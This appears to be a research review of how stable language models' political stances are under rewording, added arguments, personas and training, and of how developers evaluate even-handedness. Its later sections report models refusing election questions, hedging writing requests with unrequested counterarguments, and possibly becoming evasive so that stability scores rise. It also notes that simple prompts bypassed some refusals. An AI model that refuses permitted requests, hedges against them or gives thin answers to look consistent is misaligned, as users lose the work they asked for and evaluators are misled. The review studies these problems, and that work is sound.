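In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) tested whether models keep their position when they read an argument. They gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, each presented alone, with a supporting argument, and with an opposing one. They called a stance stable if it stayed the same in all three conditions. Most instruction-tuned models lean left, so the researchers trained some of them on right-wing answers to create right-leaning models. The table shows how often each group took a left-wing or right-wing stance on the bare statement and whether it kept that stance.

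| Stance on the bare statement | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Left, kept | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Left, changed | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Right, kept | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Right, changed | 17.1% | 21.1% |

The left-leaning models changed 52 per cent of their stances and the right-leaning ones 42 per cent. To produce each opposing argument, the researchers had a model negate the statement and add a rhetorical question supporting the negated version. Models often mishandle negation alone, so some of the changes may be due to the negation rather than the argument. Testing the negated statement without an argument would have separated the two effects.

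Changing a stance after reading an argument is also not clearly a fault, since a person who never did so would be stubborn. But this kind of stability seems to predict how easily training can reverse a stance. After the researchers trained left-leaning models on right-wing answers, about 58 per cent of the previously unstable left-wing stances became stable right-wing ones. They report that stable left-wing stances switched much less often, but give no figure.

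#### System prompts

The largest shifts came from instructions to adopt an ideology. Bućan and colleagues used the system prompt to give each model one of 12 personas, such as a hardline social authoritarian or a revolutionary economic leftist. The personas accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in economic scores and 93 per cent of the variance in social progressivism scores. Differences between the seven models accounted for less than 3 per cent.

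These percentages depend on the study's design, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because they chose personas that cover the political spectrum. They contrast their result with a study by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording. In that study, differences between models explained more than 90 per cent of the variance. The two results are compatible because a factor can explain variance only if the researchers vary it.

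The length of the personas doesn't explain the movement. A politically neutral persona of similar length moved DeepSeek's score by 3.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with an average of 37.8 for four extreme personas. The researchers ran this check only on DeepSeek.

A model that changes its answers when told to be a revolutionary leftist is following instructions, so the change isn't a failure of robustness. But it does limit what a stable compass score can predict, because the score describes the model under the system prompt used in the test, and a company building a product on the model can write a different prompt.

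### Stable answers can be slanted, wrong or unfair

Stability and neutrality are separate properties. Alali and colleagues asked DeepSeek and GPT-5 whether China's position on the territorial disputes in the South China Sea is justified. DeepSeek supported China's position and GPT-5 opposed it. Neither changed its stance when the researchers reworded the question, turned it around, added arguments or translated it into Chinese. Both models pass a stability test on this issue, although they take opposite sides.

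A model's overall political position can also be stable without being neutral, like the left-wing lean that persisted under paraphrasing in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. Measuring neutrality requires defining a neutral position, such as the midpoint between parties or a balanced account of both sides. A rewording test doesn't include such a definition, so it can't measure how far a model is from neutral.

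Stability also does not show that an answer is accurate. When Alali and colleagues asked whether China was committing human rights violations in Xinjiang, DeepSeek called the allegations "unfounded", and it did so again after the researchers added a counterargument. Whether violations took place is largely a question of fact, so checking the answer requires comparing it with the evidence.

A model's responses can be stable under rewording even if it treats people with different views unfairly. For example, it might write a persuasive speech for one party every time and refuse the other party every time, however the requests are worded. Detecting this requires matched requests from opposing sides. Bućan and colleagues note that Anthropic compares responses to such pairs in its evaluation of even-handedness, while OpenAI's evaluation looks for political refusals and uneven coverage of different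 viewpoints.

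## What an unstable result does and does not show

If rewording still flips the answer after the researcher has repeated both prompts, one wording isn't enough to establish the model's position on that item. The flip alone doesn't show why the answer changed. If a clumsy sentence caused it, the researcher needs a better variant, but if a loaded word caused it, users who choose that word will probably see the same effect.

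### Possible causes and what they predict

Suppose a model agrees that "The state should fund public broadcasters" but disagrees that "Public broadcasters should receive funding from the state". There are at least five possible explanations:

- The model has no settled stance on the issue. Its probability of agreeing should then swing widely between neutral wordings, perhaps from 90 to 10 per cent, in no consistent direction.
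- The model's stance lies near the boundary between two options. Its probability of agreeing should stay close to 50 per cent under every wording.
- The new wording carried information. Answers should move in the direction that the information suggests.
- The answer format drove the choice. The flip should disappear or change when the model answers in free text or sees the options in another order.
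- The variant was unnatural, or the model misread it. Flips should cluster on clumsy variants, and the model should also make mistakes about what those variants propose.

The first two are easy to confuse. Let $P_{iv}$ be the probability that the model agrees with item $i$ in wording $v$, and write

$$\log\frac{P_{iv}}{1-P_{iv}} = b_i + w_{iv},$$

where $b_i$ is the model's general leaning on the item and $w_{iv}$ is the effect of the wording. The most likely answer changes when the sum crosses zero. If $b_i = 0.1$, a wording effect of −0.3 lowers the probability from 52 to 45 per cent and flips the answer. If $b_i = 3$, the same effect lowers it from 95 to 94 per cent and nothing visible happens. The model is equally sensitive to wording in both cases. An unsettled stance would instead show up as wording effects that are large compared with the leaning.

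We can't tell which of these explanations accounts for some published flips. Alali and colleagues asked each question in three paraphrases. Eight of the nine models took an opposite stance under at least one paraphrase when asked which side is justified in the Kashmir dispute, but none did when asked whether women should have equal rights. Five models changed sides on whether children should make the main decisions about their own lives, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weakly held positions.

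That may be right, but the models answered each paraphrase only once, at a temperature of 0.9. A model with a weak position might pick one side 60 per cent of the time under every wording. Its three answers would then be mixed with probability $1 - (0.6^3 + 0.4^3) = 0.72$, even though the wording had no effect.

Further training can also test how settled a model's position is. In their 2025 analysis of the Political Compass Test, Kamal and colleagues trained four models on texts, half of which were politically neutral. The neutral texts significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and the political texts did so in 13. The economic score changed significantly in 11 of 16 combinations with each kind of text. Scores that move this easily after politically neutral training don't look like settled convictions. But training may also have changed how readily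 the models agree with any statement, which would move the social score without any change in their politics.

### Does inconsistency show a lack of understanding?

In *The Elusiveness of Detecting Political Bias in Language Models*, Lunardi, La Barbera and Roitero (2024) gave models Political Compass questions in their original wording and in positive and negative paraphrases. They found that subtle changes in phrasing and context influenced the models' apparent politics, and concluded that direct questions don't reliably reveal a model's political bias.

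Alali and colleagues attribute a further argument to them, which is that inconsistent answers across wordings may reflect a lack of conceptual understanding rather than a stable political bias. The reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A model that understands a proposition recognises it in different words.
2. A model that recognises a proposition, and has a stance on it, gives the same answer each time.
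3. This model gives different answers.
4. So it either doesn't understand the proposition or has no stance on it.

The second premise is the weak one. A model can recognise the proposition and still change its answer because it is almost evenly divided between the options, because their order affects its choice, or because the new wording added information.

Lack of understanding explains some failures well, such as accepting both a proposal and its negation. It explains the Kashmir result less convincingly, because GPT-5 was among the models that changed sides, and it probably understands a question about which side is justified. A nearly even split would also be least surprising in a dispute with serious arguments on both sides.

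Misunderstanding and bias can also occur in the same model. GPT-3.5, for example, gave contradictory answers to many Political Compass propositions but stayed on the libertarian left under every template.

A researcher can test understanding separately by asking the model to apply each version of a statement. For the vaccination item, the researcher could ask, "Under this policy, could a concert organizer ask a visitor for a certificate at the door?" If the model answers correctly for both wordings but changes its stance, it understood the sentences, and the researcher has to look for another cause of the change.

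### What a choice of words reveals

Two descriptions can be true in the same circumstances and still tell a listener different things, because speakers don't choose between them at random. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson reported in 2003 that people are more likely to call a half-litre glass holding a quarter of a litre of water "half full" if it was empty before, and "half empty" if it was full before. A listener who hears "half full" therefore has some evidence that the glass was empty before.

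Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. If $B$ is a background fact and $f$ is the description that the speaker chose, then

$$\frac{P(B \mid f)}{P(\text{not } B \mid f)} = \frac{P(f \mid B)}{P(f \mid \text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)}.$$

In a made-up example, a glass is equally likely to have started empty or full. Speakers call it "half full" 70 per cent of the time when it started empty and 40 per cent of the time when it started full. A listener who hears "half full" should put the odds that it started empty at $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$ to 1, a probability of 64 per cent.

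Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, use this idea to say when a reaction to wording is irrational. They call two descriptions *information equivalent* if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. In the formula, this means $P(f \mid B) = P(f \mid \text{not } B)$ for every relevant fact $B$. They argue that a reaction to wording supports the usual criticism of framing effects, that people are being incoherent, only when the descriptions are information equivalent.

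Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how this changes the interpretation of a classic result. People rate ground beef more favourably when it is labelled "75% lean" than "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations, which makes the judgment a bias. The alternative is that shoppers infer from "75% lean" that beef is usually less lean, which would be a sensible use of the label.

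Many political statements can be reworded in a way that keeps their literal meaning but changes what they suggest. "Forty per cent of asylum claims fail" and "Sixty per cent of asylum claims succeed" are equivalent if every claim either fails or succeeds. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) examines speakers' tendency to mention the part that has grown, so the first version may suggest that failures are rising. An entailment check would still accept the pair as equivalent.

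Whether the two versions still count as semantically equivalent depends on what meaning includes. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, notes that theorists usually treat this extra information as pragmatic, which means that listeners infer it from how somebody uses a sentence rather than from its literal content. On that view, the two asylum statements have the same meaning, but a model that responds to them differently hasn't necessarily made an error.

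In most rewording tests, software or a researcher chose the wording, and the choice reveals nothing about asylum claims or any other subject. The model has no information about how the wording was chosen. It was trained on text in which people mostly had reasons for their choice of words, so it may carry over inferences that usually work. In an experiment by Leong (2018), speakers who were cooperating with their listeners chose informative descriptions. A simple test is to tell the model that a computer picked the wording at random. If the flips then disappear, the model was probably drawing an inference from the choice of words. Flips that remain don't rule this out, because the model may have ignored the notice.

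A model can also infer something from the wording that has no bearing on the question. A shopper may infer something about the beef from its label, but a model mostly infers something about the person asking from the phrase "illegal immigrants". That person's politics might be a good reason to explain an answer differently, but they aren't evidence about whether an immigration policy is right, so they can explain a change of stance without justifying it.

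### Contested terms and embedded assumptions

*Framing the Narrative* tests this kind of response on ten models and ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers swapped contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants". They also tested embedded assumptions by writing separate prompts with opposing premises, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The models answered on a five-point scale and in free text, and the researchers ran every prompt five times.

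The table shows how many points the answers moved towards a political side when the prompt favoured that side instead of the other. Each range covers the models in that group. Developers publish the parameters of open-weight models, so anyone can run them.

| What changed | Models | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | Seven open-weight | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.27 to 0.92 |
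| Contested terms | Three closed | 0.16 to 1.01 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Embedded assumptions | Seven open-weight | 0.37 to 1.26 | 1.02 to 2.21 |
| Embedded assumptions | Three closed | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

Every figure is positive, so on average each model moved towards the side that the prompt favoured. Random error would move answers away from that side about as often as towards it. The multiple-choice results are also hard to explain by chance, because answers to repeated prompts were fairly consistent. For contested terms, Qwen 3.6 27B had the highest rate of contradictions, at 10.9 per cent of cases, and no other model exceeded 8.7 per cent.

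When the terms changed, the open-weight models switched sides in 24.0 per cent of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8 per cent of free-text pairs. For the closed models, the rates were 7.3 and 1.2 per cent. Nearly all the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in less than 1 per cent.

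The free-text reversal rate is less certain than the multiple-choice one. Three language models rated the stance of each text, and the reversal rate for open-weight models ranges from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on which rater is used. In a sample of 200 texts, the combined rating fell on the same side as the human judgment 80.5 per cent of the time. The average shifts are more certain, since they were positive and significant with each rater alone.

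The multiple-choice results for assumptions have a different problem, which is that a model can appear to change its position when it simply agrees with both statements. The researchers reversed the scores for statements from one side, so that agreeing with them counted towards that side. A model that agrees with both "Immigration strains public services" and "Immigration helps the economy grow" therefore scores 2 on one and 4 on the other, a difference of two points. But both statements can be true, and a model that agrees with everything would get the same result. The researchers therefore interpret the gap as a difference in agreement, not a change in policy stance. The contested terms avoid this problem because both versions ask the same question, so a general tendency to agree cancels out.

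The effect also varied by topic. The contested terms shifted answers by 1.10 points on the war in Gaza and 1.01 on gun control, but only 0.28 on immigration. A test that used only immigration vocabulary, perhaps the most familiar example of political wording, would have found a much smaller effect.

Another part of the experiment supports the idea that models respond to information about the user. The researchers kept the survey questions fixed and added a short biography of the person asking. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, and by 0.61 and 0.68 in the two closed models that answered often enough to include. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. So stating the user's politics explicitly moves answers in the same direction as politically loaded terms do. This doesn't prove that the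 terms work through an inference about the user, since the models may have learned to associate certain words with certain opinions.

The same reasoning applies to variants that a researcher intended to be neutral. People who haven't seen the answers can mark which version in each pair sounds more left-wing, and the researcher can count how many flips go in the marked direction. If 15 of 20 independent flips do, the variants probably weren't neutral, because chance would produce a count at least that high only about 2 per cent of the time.

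Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025), in *PolBiX*, designed a test in which the right answer is easier to define. They replaced words in German political claims with euphemisms or harsher terms and had models fact-check each version. The versions make the same factual claim, so the verdict should be the same whatever the wording suggests about the speaker.

### Added arguments in simulated conversations

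A model can also pick up information from the conversation around a question. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had models predict whether particular Reddit users would support, oppose or be neutral towards the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. They then revised the last message from another user and repeated the prediction. With support scored as 1, neutrality as 0 and opposition as −1, the average across 1,821 conversations was 0.179 before any revision.

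| Revision to the other user's message | Average shift | Shift relative to 0.179 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 | −4.0% |
| Clearer explanation | +0.031 | +17.5% |
| Added arguments | +0.080 | +44.8% |
| Replacement with a meme | +0.088 | +49.3% |

The percentages make the shifts look larger than they are because the starting averages are close to zero. Added arguments moved the average by nearly the same amount for Llama (0.125) and Claude (0.113), but the percentage shifts are 93.9% and 48.4% because Llama started lower. If eight users in a hundred moved up one step and nobody else moved, the average would shift by 0.080.

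Paraphrasing barely changed the average and new arguments changed it more, which fits the information explanation. The researchers found the same order of effects in 1,200 further conversations about nuclear energy, universal basic income, the keto diet and the stock market launch of SpaceX. But the near-zero average for paraphrases doesn't show that individual predictions were stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

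It is also unclear how much a prediction should change. Zhang and colleagues designed the added arguments to encourage a more positive view, and some real users would find them persuasive. The researchers say they don't test whether the simulated shifts match those of real people. The same question applies to the simulated Pennsylvania vote, where the answers changed after the briefing lost some of its content.

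### Do people change their answers too?

Kamal and colleagues (2025) argue that instability counts against using political questionnaires on models because people "do not change their responses to these tests for different framings". They report no experiment with people and cite no source for this claim.

It is wrong as a general claim about survey questions. In experiments dating back to the 1940s, survey researchers asked some people whether the government should forbid things such as public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should allow them. More people said the government should not allow the speeches than said it should forbid them, although the two seem to amount to the same policy. The information explanation may apply here too, because "forbid" suggests an active ban, while "not allow" can suggest merely withholding permission.

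Each person in these experiments sees only one version of the question, so the results can't show which individuals would have changed their answer. But if a share $p_1$ of people oppose the speeches under one wording and a share $p_2$ under the other, at least $|p_1 - p_2|$ of people would answer differently if the wording changed. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

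Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on framing in people and concluded that its effects are powerful but not inevitable. People may give quite steady answers to plain paraphrases, as Ceron and colleagues' six students did. Kamal and colleagues' claim might therefore be roughly true of neutral rewordings, such as replacing "opinion" with "view". To confirm it, researchers would need to give people that paper's ten templates and repeat one of them, because people also change their answers when the wording stays the same.

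Models don't always show the same response biases as people. Rupprecht and colleagues list *primacy bias*, a preference for the first option, among the human biases that motivated their study, but all nine models they tested favoured the last option. A flip that resembles a human framing effect may therefore have a different cause, so evidence that people react to a word doesn't establish why a model does.

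### Where the shift appears inside a model

Huang and colleagues looked inside their four models to see where the effect of a rewrite appears. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word piece. In *activation patching*, a researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. The procedure had four steps:

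1. Run the model on the original statement and save its activations.
2. Run it on the rewritten statement and record how its answer probabilities differ.
3. Run the rewritten statement again, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the answer probabilities return to those for the original.

If $P_o$, $P_r$ and $P_p$ are the answer probabilities for the original, rewritten and patched runs, the share of the difference that patching removes is

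$$R = 1 - \frac{W_1(P_p, P_o)}{W_1(P_r, P_o)},$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. A value of 1 means that patching fully restored the original answer, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative value means that it made the difference larger.

Copying the whole output of a layer restored the answers best, especially in the middle and later layers. Copying only part of a layer's output had much less effect, and in the larger models it mostly moved answers towards neutral. The pattern was similar for rewrites that keep the meaning and rewrites that reverse it.

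The researchers replaced activations only at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Copying the last layer's output there has to restore the original answer completely, because the model calculates the answer from those numbers alone. The informative finding is that restoration is already strong from the middle layers onward, which suggests that the model has largely formed its answer by then.

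In the study by Huang and colleagues, only the two 4B models provide evidence on rewrites that keep the meaning, and for Qwen3 4B that evidence covers only one construction, the it-cleft. The study left out rewrites that caused too few flips, which left only negations and opposites for both larger models. For these, Huang and colleagues patched the pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its stance, so the results for the larger models show how a justified change of answer reaches the output.

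Patching can't show which explanation of a flip is correct, because the difference has to pass through the later layers to affect the answer whether the model misread a sentence, took its emphasis as a hint or was nearly undecided. The researchers acknowledge that they found where a shift can be undone, rather than where it originates. Patching the changed words in early layers might get closer to the origin. This would be easier with pairs that differ in a single word of equal length.

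In the same study, clefts changed answers more than passives did. If clumsiness were the main cause, the awkward passives should have had the larger effect. Clefts add emphasis, so their larger effect fits the information explanation slightly better. Ratings of how natural each rewrite sounds would allow a fairer test.

### Tests that separate the explanations

An item may flip for more than one reason, and different items may flip for different reasons. Running the follow-up tests on some items that didn't flip helps show what is distinctive about those that did. The researcher should also collect new answers to the original pair of wordings, because some items will have flipped by chance, and these will look steadier the second time whatever the researcher changes.

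| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No settled stance | Write ten more natural, neutral variants and run each 20 to 30 times | The probability of agreeing varies widely, with no link to tone, grammar or option order |
| Stance near the boundary | Estimate the probability of each answer under both wordings, and repeat the test with a finer scale | The probability stays near 50 per cent, and answers on the finer scale move only slightly around the midpoint |
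| The wording carried information | Keep the original wording and state the suspected information in a separate sentence | The added sentence moves answers in the same direction as the rewording did |
| The answer format drove the choice | Run both wordings with the options in each order, and again in free text | The flip follows the position of an option, or disappears in free text |
| The variant was unnatural or misread | Rewrite the clumsy variant, and ask what each version would permit | The flip disappears after the repair, or the model makes mistakes only about the clumsy version |
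| The model doesn't understand the issue | Ask it to apply the policy to concrete cases, and add a meaning-reversing control | It makes mistakes under every wording and accepts both the statement and its opposite |

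## Reporting the result and reducing the sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues printed all eight of their Pennsylvania briefings, which is the only reason readers can tell that the versions differ in content. Readers can't check this when a paper prints only one or two variants.

### What to report

The table is a filled-in report for an invented test of ten templates.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Model X, version of 14 August 2026, through the developer's programming interface; no system prompt or web search; temperature 1 |
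| Dates | 1 to 3 September 2026 |
| Items | 60 policy statements from a voting advice application; agreeing is left-wing on 30 and right-wing on 30 |
| Variants | Ten templates, all printed in full; item wording unchanged |
| Equivalence check | Five readers with different politics judged 16 candidate templates and rejected six, listed with their reasons |
| Repeats | Five per prompt in each of two option orders, 6,000 answers in total |
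| Unusable answers | 180 refusals and 60 unreadable replies (4 per cent together); between 1 and 9 per cent by template |
| Sampling noise | Two runs of one prompt matched 93 per cent of the time; runs of two different templates matched 88 per cent |
| Single items | 47 stayed on one side under all ten templates, nine changed sides under one or two, and four under three or more; all 13 listed |
| Reversed items | The model switched sides on 49 of 60 negations |
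| Overall score | −0.31 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right); from −0.38 to −0.22 by template |
| Claim | On these dates, this version leaned left on these 60 statements under all ten templates |

The claim doesn't extend to other wordings of the items, other languages, free text or the developer's own app, because the test varied none of these.

Whether a model states a political preference can depend on how it is accessed. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races and told them not to hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97 per cent of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92 per cent when accessed through developer programming interfaces. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok at first declined to answer the same question.

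Dates and exact wording matter for a similar reason. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers had ChatGPT users ask election questions from their own accounts before and after the US midterms. The users named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked which Senate candidate fitted it. ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 after it.

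Chance can't plausibly explain that rise, but the rewording wasn't the only change that could have caused it. By the second round, which asked "who should I have voted for", the election was over and ChatGPT had stopped citing the official voting-information source that had appeared in 78 per cent of its earlier answers to such questions. Even a better design would struggle to separate the effect of the tense from that of the date, because the past-tense question makes little sense before an election and the present-tense question makes little sense after it.

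### Averaging over variants

If no single wording has a special claim to be the right one, a researcher can average over many. With $P_{iv}$ as the probability that the model agrees with item $i$ in variant $v$, the average is

$$\bar{P}_i = \sum_v w_v P_{iv}, \qquad \sum_v w_v = 1,$$

where the weight $w_v$ is the share of prompts that variant $v$ stands for. Equal weights estimate the answer to a prompt drawn at random from whatever collection the variants represent.

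The choice of weights can reverse the result. A model might agree with a policy 80 per cent of the time when asked for its opinion, but support it in only 30 per cent of the blog posts it writes. Weighting the two tasks equally gives 55 per cent support. If nine in ten real requests are for blog posts, weighting by actual use gives 35 per cent.

An average also doesn't show whether the model stays near the middle under every wording or swings from one side to the other. Averaging makes the researcher's estimate more stable but leaves the model as sensitive as before, so a user who sends one prompt still gets an answer that depends on its wording.

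#### Templates from real requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, based their templates on messages people had sent to language models. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations and removed non-English and obviously irrelevant ones. They then used GPT-4 to find 32,100 messages about political issues and, among those, 8,700 that asked for help with writing.

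Four graduate students turned these requests into templates. They replaced the issue with a placeholder and deleted anything that favoured a side, but kept the spelling and punctuation. A request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". The researchers combined the resulting 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each in three framings, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", to produce $3{,}916 \times 212 \times 3 = 2{,}490{,}576$ prompts. They used 1,000 of the templates in their experiments and collected five responses to each prompt.

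IssueBench's templates set different tasks, such as writing an essay or "a very bad and chaotic rap", so they are not variants in the strict sense. IssueBench measures the stance a model tends to take across many writing requests, and a difference between two templates is not evidence of sensitivity to neutral wording.

Using real requests doesn't automatically give each phrasing the right weight. The students wrote 5,362 templates, and removing duplicates left 3,916, so a phrasing that many people used counts no more than one that a single person used. Some of the requests also came from volunteers who tried models on free research websites, and these may differ from ordinary users' requests. The results apply to writing assistance in English.

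Röttger and colleagues sort responses into five categories from "only pro" to "only con", plus one for refusals, and count a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses fall in the same category. With neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the tendency was for or against rather than neutral. This rule can overstate consistency, because up to half the responses may take another stance. It can also understate consistency. If a model's responses are split evenly between "only pro" and "mostly pro", with a few neutral, no category reaches half even though nearly all the responses are in favour. Publishing the full distribution for each issue avoids both problems.

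Llama 3.1 8B refused most of the time on one issue with neutral framing and on 24 issues with positive framing. A score that dropped refusals would hide this difference, so it matters to keep them as a category. The issues include racism and domestic violence, so many of those refusals were probably appropriate.

### Supplying example answers

Some researchers have tried to make the answers steadier. Zhou and colleagues gave their simulated voters a system prompt, but it brought only minor improvements, which they didn't quantify. Haller and colleagues had more success with *Questionnaire Modeling*, in which the model sees sixty questions with a Swiss politician's answers and predicts the politician's answer to the next one.

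They repeated this with 192 members of parliament and calculated a bias score for each target question:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i.$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's probability that politician $i$ says yes, and $A_i$ is 1 if that politician said yes and 0 otherwise. They measured how much the score varied across 50 paraphrases of each of seven target questions. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points for the instruction-tuned models without examples, with examples that had randomly assigned answers, and with examples that had real answers. The last column shows how often the model predicted the politician's answer correctly.

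| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 | 88.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 37.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 65.8% |

Adding real answers to the prompt as examples reduced the variation by 62 per cent in the largest Llama model but by only 14 per cent in GPT-3.5. Part of the reduction may come from averaging over 192 politicians, since the test without examples has only one prompt per paraphrase.

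OLMo had the largest reduction in sensitivity, 69 per cent, but only because it predicted "no" in 1,156 of 1,222 cases. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 61.6 per cent of the time, far more often than OLMo was. The accuracy column therefore shows which models became less sensitive to wording while still using their input.

Random answers worked about as well as real ones for the smaller models, so much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model the expected format. But the choice of examples still affects the result. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, random and real answers gave almost the same average variation (4.0 and 4.3 points) but opposite signs of bias on the environment question. The last example before the target question also had a strong influence.

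Questionnaire Modeling also changes what is measured. Predicting a politician's answers well shows that a model can follow context, but the model may still lean one way when a user asks the question without any context.

### Training for consistency

Instruction tuning seems to make models less sensitive to the answer format. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on 1,235 opinion questions, each with five reworded answer scales and six option orders. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the responses by about half. When the options were in random order, removing labels such as A and B, which is easy for a researcher to do, made the tuned models even more consistent.

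Haller and colleagues found the opposite pattern across paraphrases of the question. With real examples, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B varied by 4.6 and 4.3 points, compared with 16.2 and 14.5 points for the tuned versions. The two studies reworded different parts of the prompt, and the base models had sixty examples showing the format.

The base 70B model was also less decisive than the tuned version. Across all questions and politicians, its probability of yes averaged 55 per cent. The standard deviation was 9 points, compared with 41 points for the tuned version. A model that stays near 55 per cent whatever the question will also change little when the wording changes. This explains less about the 8B models, whose standard deviations were 23 and 38 points.

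A more direct method is to train a model to answer equivalent prompts alike. For two equivalent prompts $p_1$ and $p_2$, the developer adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D\big(P(\cdot \mid p_1),\, P(\cdot \mid p_2)\big).$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two answer distributions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Elazar and colleagues used a penalty of this kind on their factual sentence patterns and found that it made BERT more consistent.

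The penalty is zero for any model that gives every prompt the same answer. With facts, the first term discourages this, because one answer can't be right for every question. Political opinions have no correct answers to prevent it, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to become neutral on everything. Adding reversed statements to the training set would help, as long as the developer doesn't require the model to reverse its answer every time. The evaluation should use new variants written by someone else, since a model can learn to treat the training paraphrases alike and still answer others differently.

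### How OpenAI and Anthropic vary their prompts

Both companies have published evaluations of political bias that change the slant of a prompt, but neither published design tests neutral rewording.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. The neutral question about the border asks what role it plays in "security, humanitarian concerns, and economic interests", while the charged conservative one says that the country is being invaded and asks why the army isn't used.

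Neutral and charged prompts on the same topic are different questions, so the answers should differ in content. OpenAI expects only the objectivity to stay constant, and uses the GPT-5 thinking model to score each response for five faults, including one-sided coverage, opinions stated as the model's own and unjustified refusals. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity the most. The evaluation has only one neutral question per topic, so it can't show whether another neutral wording would have scored differently.

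Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing political sides, for example one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. The pairs cover nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. A grading model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused. All pairs count equally, but Anthropic notes that weighting topics by their public importance might be better.

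Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results for the same 1,350 pairs with and without the system prompt used on the company's website. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also has a section on political even-handedness.

Either company could add neutral rewording with little extra work. For the paired requests, this would mean writing a few plain rewordings of each pair, changing both requests in the same way, and counting how often the verdict on even-handedness changes.

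### Steadier scores from evasive answers

Training or prompting a model for a higher stability score may raise the score by making the model say less. The consumer chatbots that declined to recommend a candidate would have looked perfectly stable on that question. According to Convovo's lead researcher, simple prompts got around the refusals, and the chatbots' recommendations then largely matched those from the APIs.

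Balanced answers can have the same effect on the score. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* covers a *Washington Post* test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7 per cent. It would probably look stable under most rewordings, like a model that nearly always picks the middle of a scale. Users often want a balanced answer on a contested question, so a high score isn't in itself a sign of evasion, but a few empty sentences can score as high as a careful account of both sides.

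Automatic graders can also miss this difference. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Refusal rates are a partial check on whether a model became more even-handed by engaging less. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on even-handedness and refused less often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it didn't. On the company's website, the share of responses that acknowledged opposing views rose from 59.5 to 75.8 per cent.

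Anthropic counts that rise as an improvement, but IssueBench would count some of it as a fault. When a user asks for a text about something being good and the model adds the drawbacks, Röttger and colleagues call it hedging, a mild failure to follow the request. GPT-4o-mini usually responded this way on 77 of the 212 positively framed issues. A model trained to add counterarguments everywhere would score better on Anthropic's evaluation and worse on IssueBench, so a stability score needs a separate measure of whether the model did the task.
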